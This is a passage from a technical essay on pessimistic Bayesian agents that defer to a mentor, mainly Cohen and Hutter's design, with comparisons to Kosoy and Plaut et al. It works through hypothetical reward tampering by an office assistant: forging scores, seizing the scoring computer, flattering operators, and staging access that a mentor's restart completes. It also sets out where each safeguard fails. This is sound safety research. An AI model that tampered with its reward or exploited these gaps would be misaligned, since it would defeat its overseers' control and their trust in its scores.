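The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. A model is in the top set exactly when the models ranked above it have a total weight of no more than $\beta$. If the proximal model has a weight of 0.40, the distal model 0.35 and 25 other models 0.01 each, a $\beta$ of 0.40 is enough to include the distal model, although the condition requires more than 0.65. Similarly, if all the distal models together have a weight $W$, any $\beta$ above $1-W$ puts at least one of them in the top set. It is therefore enough for the firm that the family of distal models as a whole is probable enough, even if no single description of the operator's satisfaction is.

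With only two models, the distal model stays in the top set until the proximal model is more than $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times as probable. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit of description and both models have fitted the data equally well, the distal model stays in the top set as long as its description is at most $\log_2(\beta/(1-\beta))$ bits longer than the proximal model's.

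| Pessimism level | Highest odds, proximal to distal, at which the distal model stays | Extra bits the distal model can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.98 | 49 to 1 | 5.6 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 6.6 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 10.0 |

Pessimism is a large improvement by this measure. The averaging assistant tests tampering unless it considers the distal model at least 25 times as likely as the proximal one. A pessimistic assistant with a $\beta$ of 0.98 refrains even when it considers the proximal model 49 times as likely, so the evidence needed to make it tamper is more than a thousand times as strong. This limit does not depend on the discount factor. Greater foresight makes an averaging learner more willing to test tampering, but it leaves the pessimistic learner's top set unchanged and only narrows the margin by which honest work wins.

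Above the limit, the protection ends completely, because a distal model outside the top set has no influence on the learner's choice, whether its weight is 0.019 or one in a billion. The overseers would see no gradual change beforehand, since the assistant behaves the same at a proximal weight of 0.70 as at 0.979. In the idealised design, they could read the weights and intervene in time, but a learner that only approximates Bayesian reasoning may have no explicit weights to read.

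A low $\beta$ can make the learner less cautious than one that averages. Suppose the assistant cannot see its rewards and must choose between honest work and permanent tampering, with a weight of 0.75 on the proximal model and 0.25 on the other. Permanent tampering has an average value of 0.75, so an averaging assistant chooses honest work, which is worth 0.8. With a $\beta$ of 0.7, the pessimistic assistant considers only the proximal model, values tampering at 1 and tampers. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the learner relies on its single most probable model. Pessimism adds caution only when $\beta$ is high enough for the learner to also consider models in which tampering does not pay.

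The learner's usefulness depends on the threshold, so a cleverer definition would not remove it. When discussing whether their learner could outperform its mentor, Cohen and Hutter suggest as a rough guide that it will act on a generalisation about the world if the evidence supports that generalisation with more confidence than the learner's pessimism level. They think that people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, so even a 99% pessimistic learner could do better than people do. But "reward follows the typed number" is also a generalisation about the world, and the learner will act on it too once it is sure enough. The firm needs an assistant that becomes confident about invoices, clients and travel while remaining in doubt about the source of its reward.

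### How a distal model loses weight

A distal model can start with too little weight to stay in the top set. If both models fit the data equally well and the distal one takes five more bits to describe, the odds against it are 32 to 1, and a $\beta$ of 0.98 keeps it in the set. With six more bits the odds are 64 to 1, and it drops out. In an office, the proximal model may well be the shorter one, so the assistant could be confident that tampering pays before it answers its first message, and no amount of uneventful experience would correct this.

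The firm still has a much wider margin for error than with an averaging learner. The averaging assistant would run a test unless the distal model was about 4.6 bits shorter than the proximal one. With a $\beta$ of 0.98, the distal model can be 5.6 bits longer. If the firm complicates the proximal model, for example by flagging false rewards with a button, each bit this adds to the proximal model but not the distal one halves the odds against the distal model. Such measures are more promising when combined with pessimism, because the intended explanation no longer has to be the simpler of the two.

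Operators' mistakes can reduce the distal model's weight later. Suppose that the operator mistypes 0.9 as 0.09, as before, and that the assistant can read both the operator's praise for the report and a log of the scores as typed. The proximal model gave the reward of 0.09 a probability close to 1, while the distal model gave it, say, only 1 in 20 because the operator was evidently pleased. The initial weights were 0.6 for the proximal model and 0.4 for the distal model, so the odds in favor of the proximal model rise from 1.5:1 to 30:1, and its weight rises to about 0.97. A second such mistake raises the odds to 600:1 and the weight to about 0.998. An assistant with a $\beta$ of 0.98 therefore keeps the distal model after one visible mistake and drops it after two.

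The mistakes have to be visible in this sense, because an assistant that sees only its rewards cannot tell a typing error from a harsh judgement and so learns little about which model is right. The firm can reduce the danger by asking the operator to confirm each score before sending it. Hiding the praise or the log might also help, but an assistant that knows less about what its operator thinks will probably do worse work.

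A more elaborate distal model may stay in the top set despite the operator's mistakes. In this model, reward follows the operator's satisfaction except when the operator accidentally enters the wrong score, and a forged score still earns nothing. If the exception takes six bits to describe, the proximal model is about 96 times as probable as the amended one. Further mistakes do not change these odds, because both models predict them. A $\beta$ of 0.98 is too low to keep the amended model in the top set, but 0.99 is just high enough.

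Cohen and Hutter prove a general result that explains why a distal model needs such amendments if mistakes keep happening. If the true environment is among the learner's world-models, as they assume, then with probability 1 the predictions of every model in the top set converge to the truth about what happens under the learner's actual policy. Any model whose predictions do not converge loses its weight in the limit. A distal model can therefore last only if it comes to describe the reward channel's ordinary behavior correctly, including its recurring faults. It can still be wrong about a forgery that nobody has attempted, and this remaining error deters the pessimistic learner from forging its reward.

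Accidents can correct that error as well. Suppose a software fault sends the assistant a score of 1 all afternoon while the operator complains about its work. The assistant has not touched the channel, but it has seen a corrupted signal give it a high reward. The weights change just as they would after a successful forgery by the assistant, which raised the proximal model's weight from 0.6 to about 0.993 in the earlier example. A $\beta$ of 0.98 or 0.99 no longer keeps the distal model in the top set. The same could happen if the assistant watched a dishonest employee alter the scores.

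A pessimistic learner with a suitable distal model in its top set avoids forging its own reward signal, but it can still learn that a corrupted signal pays when a fault or another person corrupts it. A distal model can lose weight because its description is longer or because someone makes a typing error, and neither requires tampering by the learner. The danger therefore lies in everything else that can go wrong with the channel over years of use.

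To stay consistent with the data, a distal model needs an exception for each new kind of accident, and each exception makes it longer. If slips of the finger and software faults each require six extra bits, the proximal model becomes about 6,000 times as probable as the distal model with both exceptions, and only a $\beta$ above 0.9998 keeps that distal model in the top set. Some exceptions would also change what the model implies about tampering. If an exception covers any number that arrives while the software is faulty, the model implies that a learner could earn reward by causing the fault.

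### How much pessimism to choose

A larger top set does not always make honest work look better, so the case above for setting $\beta$ very high is incomplete. Suppose a $\beta$ of 0.98 adds a world-model in which the overseers are about to cut the score for all honest work to 0.1, while a forged score still counts in full. Honest work now has a pessimistic value of 0.1. The test is worth 1 in the new model, 1 in the original proximal model and 0.792 in the distal model, so its pessimistic value is 0.792. The assistant runs the test because its worst case is better than that of honest work. A mentor's demonstrations reduce this danger if they show that honest work keeps earning good scores, but they cannot rule out a future change of policy. A still higher $\beta$ might add a model in which any forgery ends all reward, and the assistant would then prefer honest work at 0.1 to a test at 0.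 The informal argument therefore requires that whenever the top set contains models in which honest work does badly, it also contains models in which tampering does worse.

High pessimism also reduces performance. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments in which Chris Gaskett found that extreme pessimism does more harm than good. Gaskett's learners maximised their return in the worst possible case, even if that case was improbable. Cohen and Hutter's learner ignores the least probable models, but it ignores fewer as $\beta$ approaches 1. With enough world-models in the set, some model predicts a bad result from almost anything the learner has not often seen.

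In the post on Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic learner would need more observations before it started to act for itself. He adds that it would almost certainly be less likely to earn more reward than a human, though he has not tried to prove this. He does not know how useful the learner would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. On the podcast he is more hopeful and expects the learner to outperform people. His reasons are that it can make many confident generalisations from the consequences of ordinary human actions, and that only a very strange model would predict harm from a modest improvement on those actions.

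Shah also doubts how useful pessimism would be. He compares it with impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing the world too much. Neither method requires the designers to say which outcomes are bad, and he finds it unclear whether any such method can rule out every catastrophe and still compete with other techniques. But he thinks people underrate the idea behind pessimism, since an AI system that avoids drastic actions in new situations would avoid the worst outcomes.

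A practical version would have to find the worst world-model without listing every one. Cohen suggests using an adversary, a second program that takes the learner's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but predicts that the plan will turn out badly. To deter tampering, the adversary would have to find something like the strict distal model, in which the operator discovers the forgery and stops giving reward. If it missed that model, the learner would act as though $\beta$ were too low, whatever value the designers had chosen. One of Cohen's main reasons for doubting the approach is that nobody may find an approximation that preserves the safety results.

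With a high enough $\beta$, every plan the assistant can think of may have a pessimistic value of 0. It then has no reason to prefer honest work to tampering or to anything else, and the design has it defer to the mentor. Shah worries that a learner pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer.

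## When the learner hands a decision to its mentor

Cohen and Hutter's learner defers to its mentor if every plan has a pessimistic value of 0. It may also defer when it expects the mentor to earn more than its own best plan would earn in the worst case. Neither condition includes a test for danger, which limits what a mentor can do about tampering.

### The query rule

To predict its mentor, the learner keeps a second set of hypotheses, the mentor-models. Each is a policy that the mentor might be following, such as paying the oldest invoices first. The learner gives every mentor-model a prior weight and updates it by Bayes' rule, but only on steps where the mentor acted, because the other steps carry no information about the mentor's choices. At each step it then does the following:

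1. It draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight.
2. It computes $X$, the value of following that mentor-model from now on in that world-model.
3. It computes $Y$, the highest pessimistic value of any policy.
4. It draws a random positive number, $Z$.
5. It defers if $X > Y + Z$ or if $Y = 0$. Otherwise it takes the first action of its own best policy.

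The learner draws the world-model from all its hypotheses, not only from the top set, and $X$ is not a worst-case value. In an unfamiliar situation, some model in the top set usually predicts a bad result from whatever the learner might do, so $Y$ is low. $X$ stays close to what the mentor normally earns, and because of this gap the learner hands the decision to the mentor.

The noise $Z$ turns the gap into a probability. Cohen and Hutter suggest drawing it evenly from the numbers between 0 and 2. As long as $Y$ is above 0, the probability of deferring is then

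$$\theta_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, X - Y)\big]$$

$Z$ must sometimes be very small, so that the learner eventually asks the mentor if the mentor has a lasting advantage, even a slight one. $Z$ must also sometimes exceed 1, so that the learner always has some chance of acting for itself when $Y$ is above 0.

| Situation in the office | $X$ | $Y$ | Chance of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
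| Familiar work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| An unfamiliar task that the manager handles well | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Every plan might end in no reward at all | any | 0 | 1 |
| The top set contains only the proximal model | at most 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the learner defers, the mentor chooses only one action. $X$ is the value of following the mentor indefinitely, but the learner draws again at the next step and may take back control. If a task has five unfamiliar steps and the assistant defers on each with probability 0.25, it sees the manager do the whole task only about once in a thousand attempts.

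### When the learner does not ask

In the last row of the table, the learner is confident that tampering yields high reward. Forging scores has a value of 1 in the proximal model, so $Y$ is 1. No value can exceed 1 and $Z$ is always positive, so $X$ can never exceed $Y + Z$. The learner therefore forges the scores without asking, even though this is the decision the firm would most want it to hand over.

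The assistant can fail to defer even when tampering is worth less than the maximum. For example, the ten-step plan for seizing the scoring computer is worth about 0.90 at a discount of 0.99. An honest manager earns 0.8 in every world-model, so $X$ is 0.8 and the assistant does not ask. Deferral is also unlikely when the assistant tampers because honest work has a very bad worst case. In the earlier example with overseers who might cut all honest scores to 0.1, the tampering test had a pessimistic value of 0.792. The manager's work is worth at most 0.8, so the chance of deferring is at most 0.4%.

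A distal model outside the top set does not help either. The learner may draw that model in the first step of the rule, but it then computes only what the mentor would earn there, not what its own plan would earn. It therefore does not find out that forging might earn nothing.

The rule can even make the learner defer because the mentor might tamper. Suppose both models are in the top set and honest work gives a $Y$ of 0.8. Early on, the assistant may still have some mentor-models in which the manager seizes the keyboard. If it draws one of these together with the proximal model, $X$ is 1 and it defers with a probability of 0.1. An honest manager then does ordinary work, and the tampering mentor-models lose weight. This does no harm, but the assistant deferred to get more reward, not to find out whether tampering is acceptable.

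### Matching the mentor's reward

Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance. In the first, $\mu$ is the true environment, $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy and $\pi^\beta$ the policy that the learner follows when it acts for itself. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\; \big[V_\mu^{\pi^\beta}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi^m}(h_{<t})\big] \ge 0$$

In the long run, the learner's own policy is therefore worth at least as much as the mentor's, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero. The probability of deferring, $\theta_t$, also goes to 0.

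Both results assume that the true environment is among the world-models, that the mentor's policy is among the mentor-models, and that actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. The firm could meet the last condition by setting the lowest possible score at 0.01, and $Y$ would then be 0 only finitely many times. In the forum post on Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen says that if the operators gave lower rewards, the performance results would fail but the safety results would still hold.

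If the mentor kept a fixed advantage, the learner would keep deferring and observing the results of the mentor's actions. Its top models would come to predict those results correctly, first one step ahead, then two, and so on. Once they all agreed about the mentor's next $k$ steps, the learner would take those steps itself if they gave more reward. Any remaining advantage would therefore have to lie more than $k$ steps ahead, where discounting makes it worth at most $\gamma^k$. This bound shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, so the advantage cannot stay fixed, and without it the learner has no reason to defer.

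This partly answers Shah's worry about a learner that always defers, because deferral becomes rarer over time at any $\beta$ below 1. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for learners in general environments, so a very pessimistic assistant might keep deferring for as long as the firm exists.

Matching the mentor is a safer standard than strong asymptotic optimality, which requires a learner to tamper if stable tampering remains possible. If the manager honestly earns 0.8, an assistant that honestly earns 0.8 meets the standard. So does an assistant that forges a score of 1 at every step, because the formula includes only the reward received, not the operator's satisfaction. The firm could not tell the two assistants apart by how often they ask questions, since both ask less and less. If the manager forges scores, the standard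 rises to 1 and the assistant has to match it.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison is also lenient about past mistakes. Both values in the formula start from the learner's own history. If the assistant deleted the archive in March, the theorem compares it in April with a manager who also has no archive. If the assistant has locked the operator out, the theorem compares it with a manager in an office where nobody controls the scores.

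### Departing from the mentor at any level of pessimism

Cohen and Hutter found a simple example in which the learner remains distinguishable from its mentor even as $\beta$ approaches 1. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, heads and tails. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor earns 3/4 on average. At any $\beta$, the learner's long-run share of heads stays above one half with probability 1.

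The proof uses the first performance result. At every late step the learner's policy must be worth at least about 3/4, including the steps on which it chooses tails. Suppose it chooses tails, and heads never make up more than half of its actions from then on. The best it can do is to alternate, starting with tails, and this is worth

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

This is less than 3/4 because the lower reward comes first. At a discount of 0.99, it is about 0.7487. Each choice of tails must therefore lead to a surplus of heads within a limited time. At that discount, the proof guarantees only about 50.07% heads, but a learner whose top models have all learned the two rewards would choose heads every time. Someone who watched the learner's choices long enough would become 99% certain that they did not come from a fair coin.

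Cohen and Hutter suggest that people might be glad of this departure, since heads earns more. It could be less welcome in an office. Suppose the operator scores more generously after lunch. The manager hands in reports whenever they are ready, while the assistant holds every report until the afternoon. The manager might have made any one of these deliveries, so only the pattern is new. If all the top models predict the higher afternoon scores, raising $\beta$ a little does not stop the assistant, even though its scores now partly reflect when it delivers its reports.

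### What demonstrations teach about tampering

A mentor who never tampers never shows the learner what tampering leads to. Demonstrations without accidents raise the pessimistic value of honest work, but they don't change the relative weights of the distal and proximal models. If the distal model is missing from the top set, these demonstrations therefore won't bring it back.

A new employee might notice that an experienced manager never forges a perfect score, even though it would be easy, and conclude that something must be wrong with forging. Cohen and Hutter's learner cannot draw this conclusion, because it updates its world-models and its mentor-models separately. When it sees the manager's restraint, it gives less weight to mentor-models in which the manager forges scores, but the reward that each world-model predicts for forging stays the same. The learner never assumes that its mentor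 tries to maximise reward, so it does not need to explain why the manager passes up reward.

The firm could stage a failure in which the manager forges one score in front of the operator, who then types the lowest score for a week. Every world-model that still fits the data now predicts that a forgery the operator sees will lose more reward than it gains, which deters the assistant even if only proximal models remain in the top set. But the forged score arrived as reward, which is strong evidence for the proximal model. The demonstration also deters only forgeries that the operator can notice and punish, and a capable assistant may find others.

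An outsider could also mislead the mentor. Suppose a fraudulent message persuades the manager to install an "update" that sets every score to 1. Nobody in the firm meant to tamper, but the distal model still loses most of its weight, as it did after the software fault. Mentor-models in which the manager installs such updates gain some weight. The performance results still hold, because they do not require the mentor to be careful or well informed.

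Some other designs have a person watch the learner and step in when something looks wrong. Cohen and Hutter warn that the person may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one too complicated for the person to stumble into. In their own design, the mentor chooses actions and does not have to approve the learner's plans, so the design does not depend on the mentor noticing danger. But a mentor who takes over in the middle of such a sequence may finish it. For example, the assistant may have given itself access to the scoring program in several small steps, and then defer to its manager on a routine request to restart the server. When the manager restarts it, the new access takes effect. This can happen without the assistant planning it, because $Y$ assigns values only to policies that the assistant would carry out alone.

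### Learning from the mentor's restraint

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) lets the learner draw conclusions from what its mentor, or "advisor", avoids. Each of the learner's hypotheses describes how the world responds to actions and what the advisor would do in that world. In every hypothesis the advisor is "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that permanently lowers the reward still attainable, and it always has at least a small probability of taking an optimal action.

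The learner draws a hypothesis, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while and then draws again. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it has not yet discarded as too improbable. If even one of them implies that the advisor would never take that action, the learner delegates to the advisor. It may therefore have to delegate even when it is almost sure that an action would bring high reward. Cohen and Hutter's rule does not achieve this.

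The performance guarantee is also stronger, because Kosoy compares the learner with the best possible policy instead of the advisor's. Her bound on the shortfall, or regret, shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, so making $1-\gamma$ a hundred times smaller reduces the bound by a factor of about 3.2. But the guarantee requires a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions.

Her guarantee does not cover a corrupted reward, because all the hypotheses share one reward function that depends on the state of the world. If a state with forged scores brings a reward of 1 forever, forging is optimal, and a sane advisor has to forge with some probability. An honest manager fails this condition. A manager who permanently secures the keyboard also fails it, because that removes any later chance of the higher reward.

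An earlier essay, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), does allow for corrupt states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward is reliable. Two hypotheses may disagree about rewards in corrupt states, but they must agree wherever both consider the state uncorrupted. The proof replaces all corrupt states with a dead end where the reward is 0 forever. This has the same effect as the strict distal model in the office, but the designers build it into every hypothesis, so they do not have to hope that it gets enough weight.

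The protection requires that the advisor never take an action with any chance of leading to a corrupt state. A manager who opens an attachment with a one-in-a-million chance of infecting the scoring computer violates this requirement. There must also always be a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption. Kosoy calls the requirement "unrealistic for humans in the real world", since it assumes an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe. A later essay, *catastrophe mitigation using drl*, partly relaxes this. In some limiting cases, its learner almost certainly prevents a catastrophe that the advisor alone would almost certainly fail to prevent. However, the essay treats corrupt states much as before.

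The designers can also hide the reward from the learner. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the advisor knows the environment and the reward function, while the learner knows neither and has to learn from what the advisor does. The learner receives no reward signal it could tamper with, but it depends more on the advisor. According to Kosoy, the proof for that setting requires an advisor who is more likely to choose the optimal action than any other action.

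### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner also never observes its payoff. At each step it sees an input, such as a message and its context, and either acts or asks for help. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The learner tries to maximize the product of all the payoffs, because small risks add up. A 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of a thousand steps leaves only about a 37% chance of avoiding it throughout.

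The learner asks when an input is too unlike those that the mentor has already dealt with. For this to work, the mentor's answer in one situation must be nearly as good in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues write $\mu_t(x, y)$ for the payoff of action $y$ on input $x$, and assume that for some constant $L$

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

They prove that, even with this assumption, a learner in general either asks the mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless, their algorithm eventually avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor, while its rate of asking falls to zero.

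Such a learner never estimates the reward from tampering, so confidence that tampering would be rewarded does not make it bolder. Its weak point is its measure of similarity. Suppose a genuine invoice and a fraudulent one differ only in the account number, at a distance of 0.01. Fraudsters try to make this distance as small as they can. If paying the first invoice is safe and paying the second is catastrophic, $L$ must be at least 100, and the learner can then infer very little about one invoice from the manager's answer about another.

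The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the method to learners that have to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. They compare the learner with a mentor who started from the same state, so the learner's own early mistakes count against it. The learner's history contains states, actions and the mentor's answers, but no rewards, so it cannot learn from a forged score to forge more.

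The guarantee takes many steps to become useful when situations have many features. With $n$ features, total regret over $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten features, and ignoring constants, the average regret per step falls to 0.1 only after about $10^{22}$ steps.

Both papers by Plaut and colleagues allow for a mentor who makes mistakes, but they measure the learner's regret against that mentor's performance. If the manager mistakenly pays a fraudulent invoice, the learner may pay similar ones from then on, and its regret will be zero as long as the manager would have paid them too.

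## The guarantee against unprecedented events, applied to tampering

Once every distal model has left its top set, a pessimistic learner can forge its scores without asking its mentor. Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem restrains even such a learner if $\beta$ is high enough. The theorem relies on the learner never having tampered before, and it holds even if the learner does not doubt that reward follows the typed number.

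Cohen and Hutter note that designers cannot define all bad outcomes in a complex environment, so they cannot simply program a learner to avoid them. Their theorem therefore covers new outcomes of any kind, good or bad. Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), summarises the result in terms of the mentor. If a mentor would never cause a given novel event, a sufficiently pessimistic learner trained with that mentor's help would probably not cause it either.

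### What the theorem promises

An event, $E$, is a set of histories that each end in an action. It happens at step $t$ if the history up to and including the action at that step belongs to the set. "The assistant overwrites a score" is an event if a program can detect it from the assistant's record of actions and observations. An event may depend on the whole record, as with the assistant's third email to the same client in one day.

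Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $w(\mu)$ its prior weight. Cohen and Hutter prove that

$$P\big[\text{the learner is never the first to cause } E\big] \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $c_E$ is a positive constant that is generally smaller for events that take longer to describe. The right-hand side approaches 1 as $\beta$ does. The probability covers the learner's whole life, however long that is. The mentor may still cause $E$ on a step when the learner defers, and after that the theorem no longer limits the chance that the learner causes $E$ itself.

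### The proof

The proof constructs a world-model, $\mu_E$, that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. If $E$ is the event that someone overwrites a score, $\mu_E$ describes an office like the real one, except that all reward ends after the first overwrite. Cohen and Hutter choose the learner's set of world-models so that it contains $\mu_E$ for every event $E$ that a program can check quickly enough.

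As long as $E$ has not happened, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ give the same probability to everything the learner observes. Bayes' rule therefore changes both weights by the same factor at every step, and their ratio stays fixed:

$$w(\mu_E \mid h_{<t}) = c_E\, w(\mu \mid h_{<t}), \qquad c_E = \frac{w(\mu_E)}{w(\mu)}$$

The weight of $\mu_E$ can now shrink only if the true model's weight shrinks too. This can happen by bad luck, if an unusual run of observations fits a false model better than the true one. To bound this risk, Cohen and Hutter use the inverse of the true model's weight, $1/w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$. Its expected value at the next step equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Doob's inequality, a gambler who cannot go into debt has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever multiplying the starting money by $c$. The true model's weight therefore has at most a one-in-a-hundred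 chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value.

A model is certain to be in the top set if its weight exceeds $1-\beta$. So $\mu_E$ stays in the top set until $E$ happens, unless the true model's weight ever falls to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ or below. By Doob's inequality, the probability that this happens is at most $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$, which is the failure probability in the theorem.

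When $\mu_E$ is in the top set, any policy whose next action causes $E$ has a pessimistic value of 0. If another policy has a positive pessimistic value, the learner prefers it. If no policy does, the learner defers to the mentor. The learner itself does not cause $E$ in either case.

### Certainty about the typed number

In the office, reward follows the typed number, so the true environment is a proximal model. Let $E$ be the event that the assistant first overwrites a score, and suppose that $c_E$ is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. When the true environment has a weight of 0.6, $\mu_E$ has a weight of about $5.7\times10^{-7}$. As the assistant gathers evidence that reward follows the typed number, the true environment's weight approaches 1, the distal model loses nearly all its weight, and the weight of $\mu_E$ rises to about $9.5\times10^{-7}$. Growing confidence in the proximal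 model removes the safeguard in the informal keyboard argument, but it slightly strengthens this one. The assistant can become certain of how its reward has worked so far, but until it forges a score, it has no evidence against the possibility that a forgery ends all reward.

Accidents weaken a distal model but not $\mu_E$, which copies the true environment and so already describes typing errors and software faults correctly. If a software fault sends the assistant false scores of 1 all afternoon, the ratio between the two weights does not change, because the assistant has not overwritten anything.

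The theorem also closes two gaps in the informal argument. A quiet test lost no reward in a lenient distal model, but its pessimistic value here is 0 because any overwriting ends all reward in $\mu_E$. If a very high $\beta$ adds the model in which the overseers cut honest scores to 0.1, honest work still has a higher pessimistic value than a test, 0.1 compared with 0.

None of this helps if $\beta$ is too low. An assistant with a $\beta$ of 0.98 that is nearly certain of the proximal model leaves $\mu_E$ out of its top set, values forgery at 1 and forges, just as it did with weights of 0.97 and 0.03 and a $\beta$ of 0.95. Even a $\beta$ of 0.999999 can be slightly too low. If the true environment and $\mu_E$ are the only models left, the true environment has a weight of about 0.99999905, which exceeds $\beta$ on its own. A firm that chose $\beta$ based only on the keyboard argument would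 probably get no protection from the theorem.

### How high β has to be

To keep the failure probability below a chosen $\delta$, the designers need

$$1-\beta \;\le\; \delta\, c_E\, w(\mu)$$

If $\delta$ is 0.01, $c_E$ is $2^{-20}$ and the true model's weight is 0.1, then $1-\beta$ can be at most about $9.5\times10^{-10}$, so the top set has to cover all but about a billionth of the posterior weight. Events that take more bits to describe require far more pessimism, as Cohen notes in the forum post on Cohen and Hutter's design. The table assumes that each extra bit halves $c_E$.

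| Extra bits needed to add the event to the true model | Largest $1-\beta$ if $w(\mu)=0.1$ | Largest $1-\beta$ if $w(\mu)=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $9.5\times10^{-10}$ | $8.6\times10^{-9}$ |
| 40 | $9.1\times10^{-16}$ | $8.2\times10^{-15}$ |
| 100 | $7.9\times10^{-34}$ | $7.1\times10^{-33}$ |

Twenty bits are enough to pick one item from a list of about a million, which is very little for a program that recognises tampering. But a world-model of the office already contains the network, the keyboard and the stored scores, so $\mu_E$ can refer to these and add only the rule that changing a stored score ends all reward. Nobody has measured how many bits this would take for a real system.

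The firm makes this tradeoff only once for all events of similar length. The proof fails only if the true model's weight falls too far. Otherwise, every $\mu_E$ with a $c_E$ of at least $2^{-20}$ stays in the top set until its event happens. With probability at least 0.99, the assistant is therefore never the first to cause any of these events, including those no one at the firm has thought of.

The 1% risk arises only because chance observations can lower the true model's weight. If the true environment were deterministic, the true model would have predicted every observation with certainty, and its weight could never fall. Setting $1-\beta$ just below $c_E\,w(\mu)$, or about $9.5\times10^{-8}$ in the example, would then rule out a first forgery completely.

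### Starting with the mentor in charge

A weight of 0.1 on the true model is very high for a new learner. Suppose the shortest description of the office and everything that affects it takes 1,000 bits, which is surely too few. A prior that halves the weight for every bit gives the true model a weight of about $10^{-301}$, and $1-\beta$ would have to be about $10^{-309}$. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, consider the bound loose for this reason and prove a later version that does not depend on the environment's complexity.

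Cohen and Hutter think the small prior weight is less of a problem than it looks. The firm can let the manager choose the first $N$ actions while the assistant only watches and updates its weights. The posterior at the end of this period then serves as the prior in the theorem. Suppose the false models together give each observation half the probability that the true model gives it. The true model's weight relative to theirs then doubles at every step, and the weights are equal after about 1,000 steps. The manager's work during this period is no more dangerous than it would be without an assistant.

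The mentor-led period cannot raise the true model's weight to 1, because some false models agree with the true one about everything the manager does and keep their weight relative to it however long the period lasts. These include models that predict disaster after some event the manager has not caused. If all these false models together have nine times the true model's weight, the true model's weight cannot exceed 0.1. The period also leaves $c_E$ unchanged, because the manager's ordinary work does not distinguish $\mu$ from $\mu_E$. Even if the true model's weight is close to 1, an event that takes 20 extra bits requires a $1-\beta$ of about $9.5\times10^{-9}$ or less.

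### Which acts of tampering are new

The learner's set of world-models contains a $\mu_E$ for every event that satisfies the theorem's conditions, and any one of them is enough to stop an action, so the firm does not have to decide which event $E$ stands for. The theorem therefore covers an act of tampering if the act belongs to at least one event that has not yet happened and has a short enough description.

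| Act of tampering | A short event that includes it | Has ordinary work already caused this event? |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a score on the network | An action changes a stored score | Not if people make all corrections elsewhere |
| Reporting work that the assistant has not done | A report lists a task missing from the work log | Probably not |
| Flattering the operator into higher scores | A message praises the operator | Yes |
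| Paying a technician to alter the scoring program | A payment goes to a technician | Yes |

The theorem gives better protection against breaking into a computer than against manipulating a person. Managers routinely thank and praise operators, so a flattering message is new only under a narrower description, such as undeserved praise meant to raise a score. A program that recognises such praise would have to judge both the operator's work and the purpose of the message. The program could be long enough to push $c_E$ far below what the firm's $\beta$ can cover.

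A single precedent can have the same effect. Suppose the operator mistypes a score and the manager, acting in the assistant's place, corrects the stored number. The event "an action changes a stored score" has now happened. The corresponding $\mu_E$ predicted no reward from then on, so the next positive score refutes it, and its weight falls to 0 permanently. The assistant may still have a model in which changing a score without the operator's request ends all reward. If this narrower event takes 10 more bits, $1-\beta$ has to be about a thousand times smaller. A firm that had set $1-\beta$ at $10^{-9}$ for the original event would lose its guarantee, because the bound on the failure probability rises from about 1% to more than 100%.

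"An action changes a stored score for the second time" is also an event, and specifying "second" adds only a few bits to its description. If $\beta$ was somewhat higher than necessary, the firm therefore keeps some protection after the first correction, though frequent corrections would use it up. It would be safer to make all corrections at a separate terminal that the assistant does not operate. The assistant may still see the corrected scores, but its history would then contain no action that changes a stored score.

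The theorem also requires that a program can detect the event from the history within a time limit. By step $t$, $\mu_E$ has checked for its event $t$ times, so each check may take only about $1/t$ of the running time that the designers allow a world-model. If they allow time proportional to $t^3$, for example, a check at step $t$ may take time proportional to $t^2$. The designers can raise the limit to cover events that are harder to detect, but the learner then has to consider slower world-models as well.

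Some tampering looks the same in the history as harmless behavior. Suppose a restart command is harmless on most days but on one day loads an altered scoring program, and nothing the assistant has seen distinguishes that day from the others. Any set of histories that includes the harmful restart then also includes restarts that look just like it. If the assistant has restarted the server before in similar circumstances, the theorem does not guarantee that it won't do so again.

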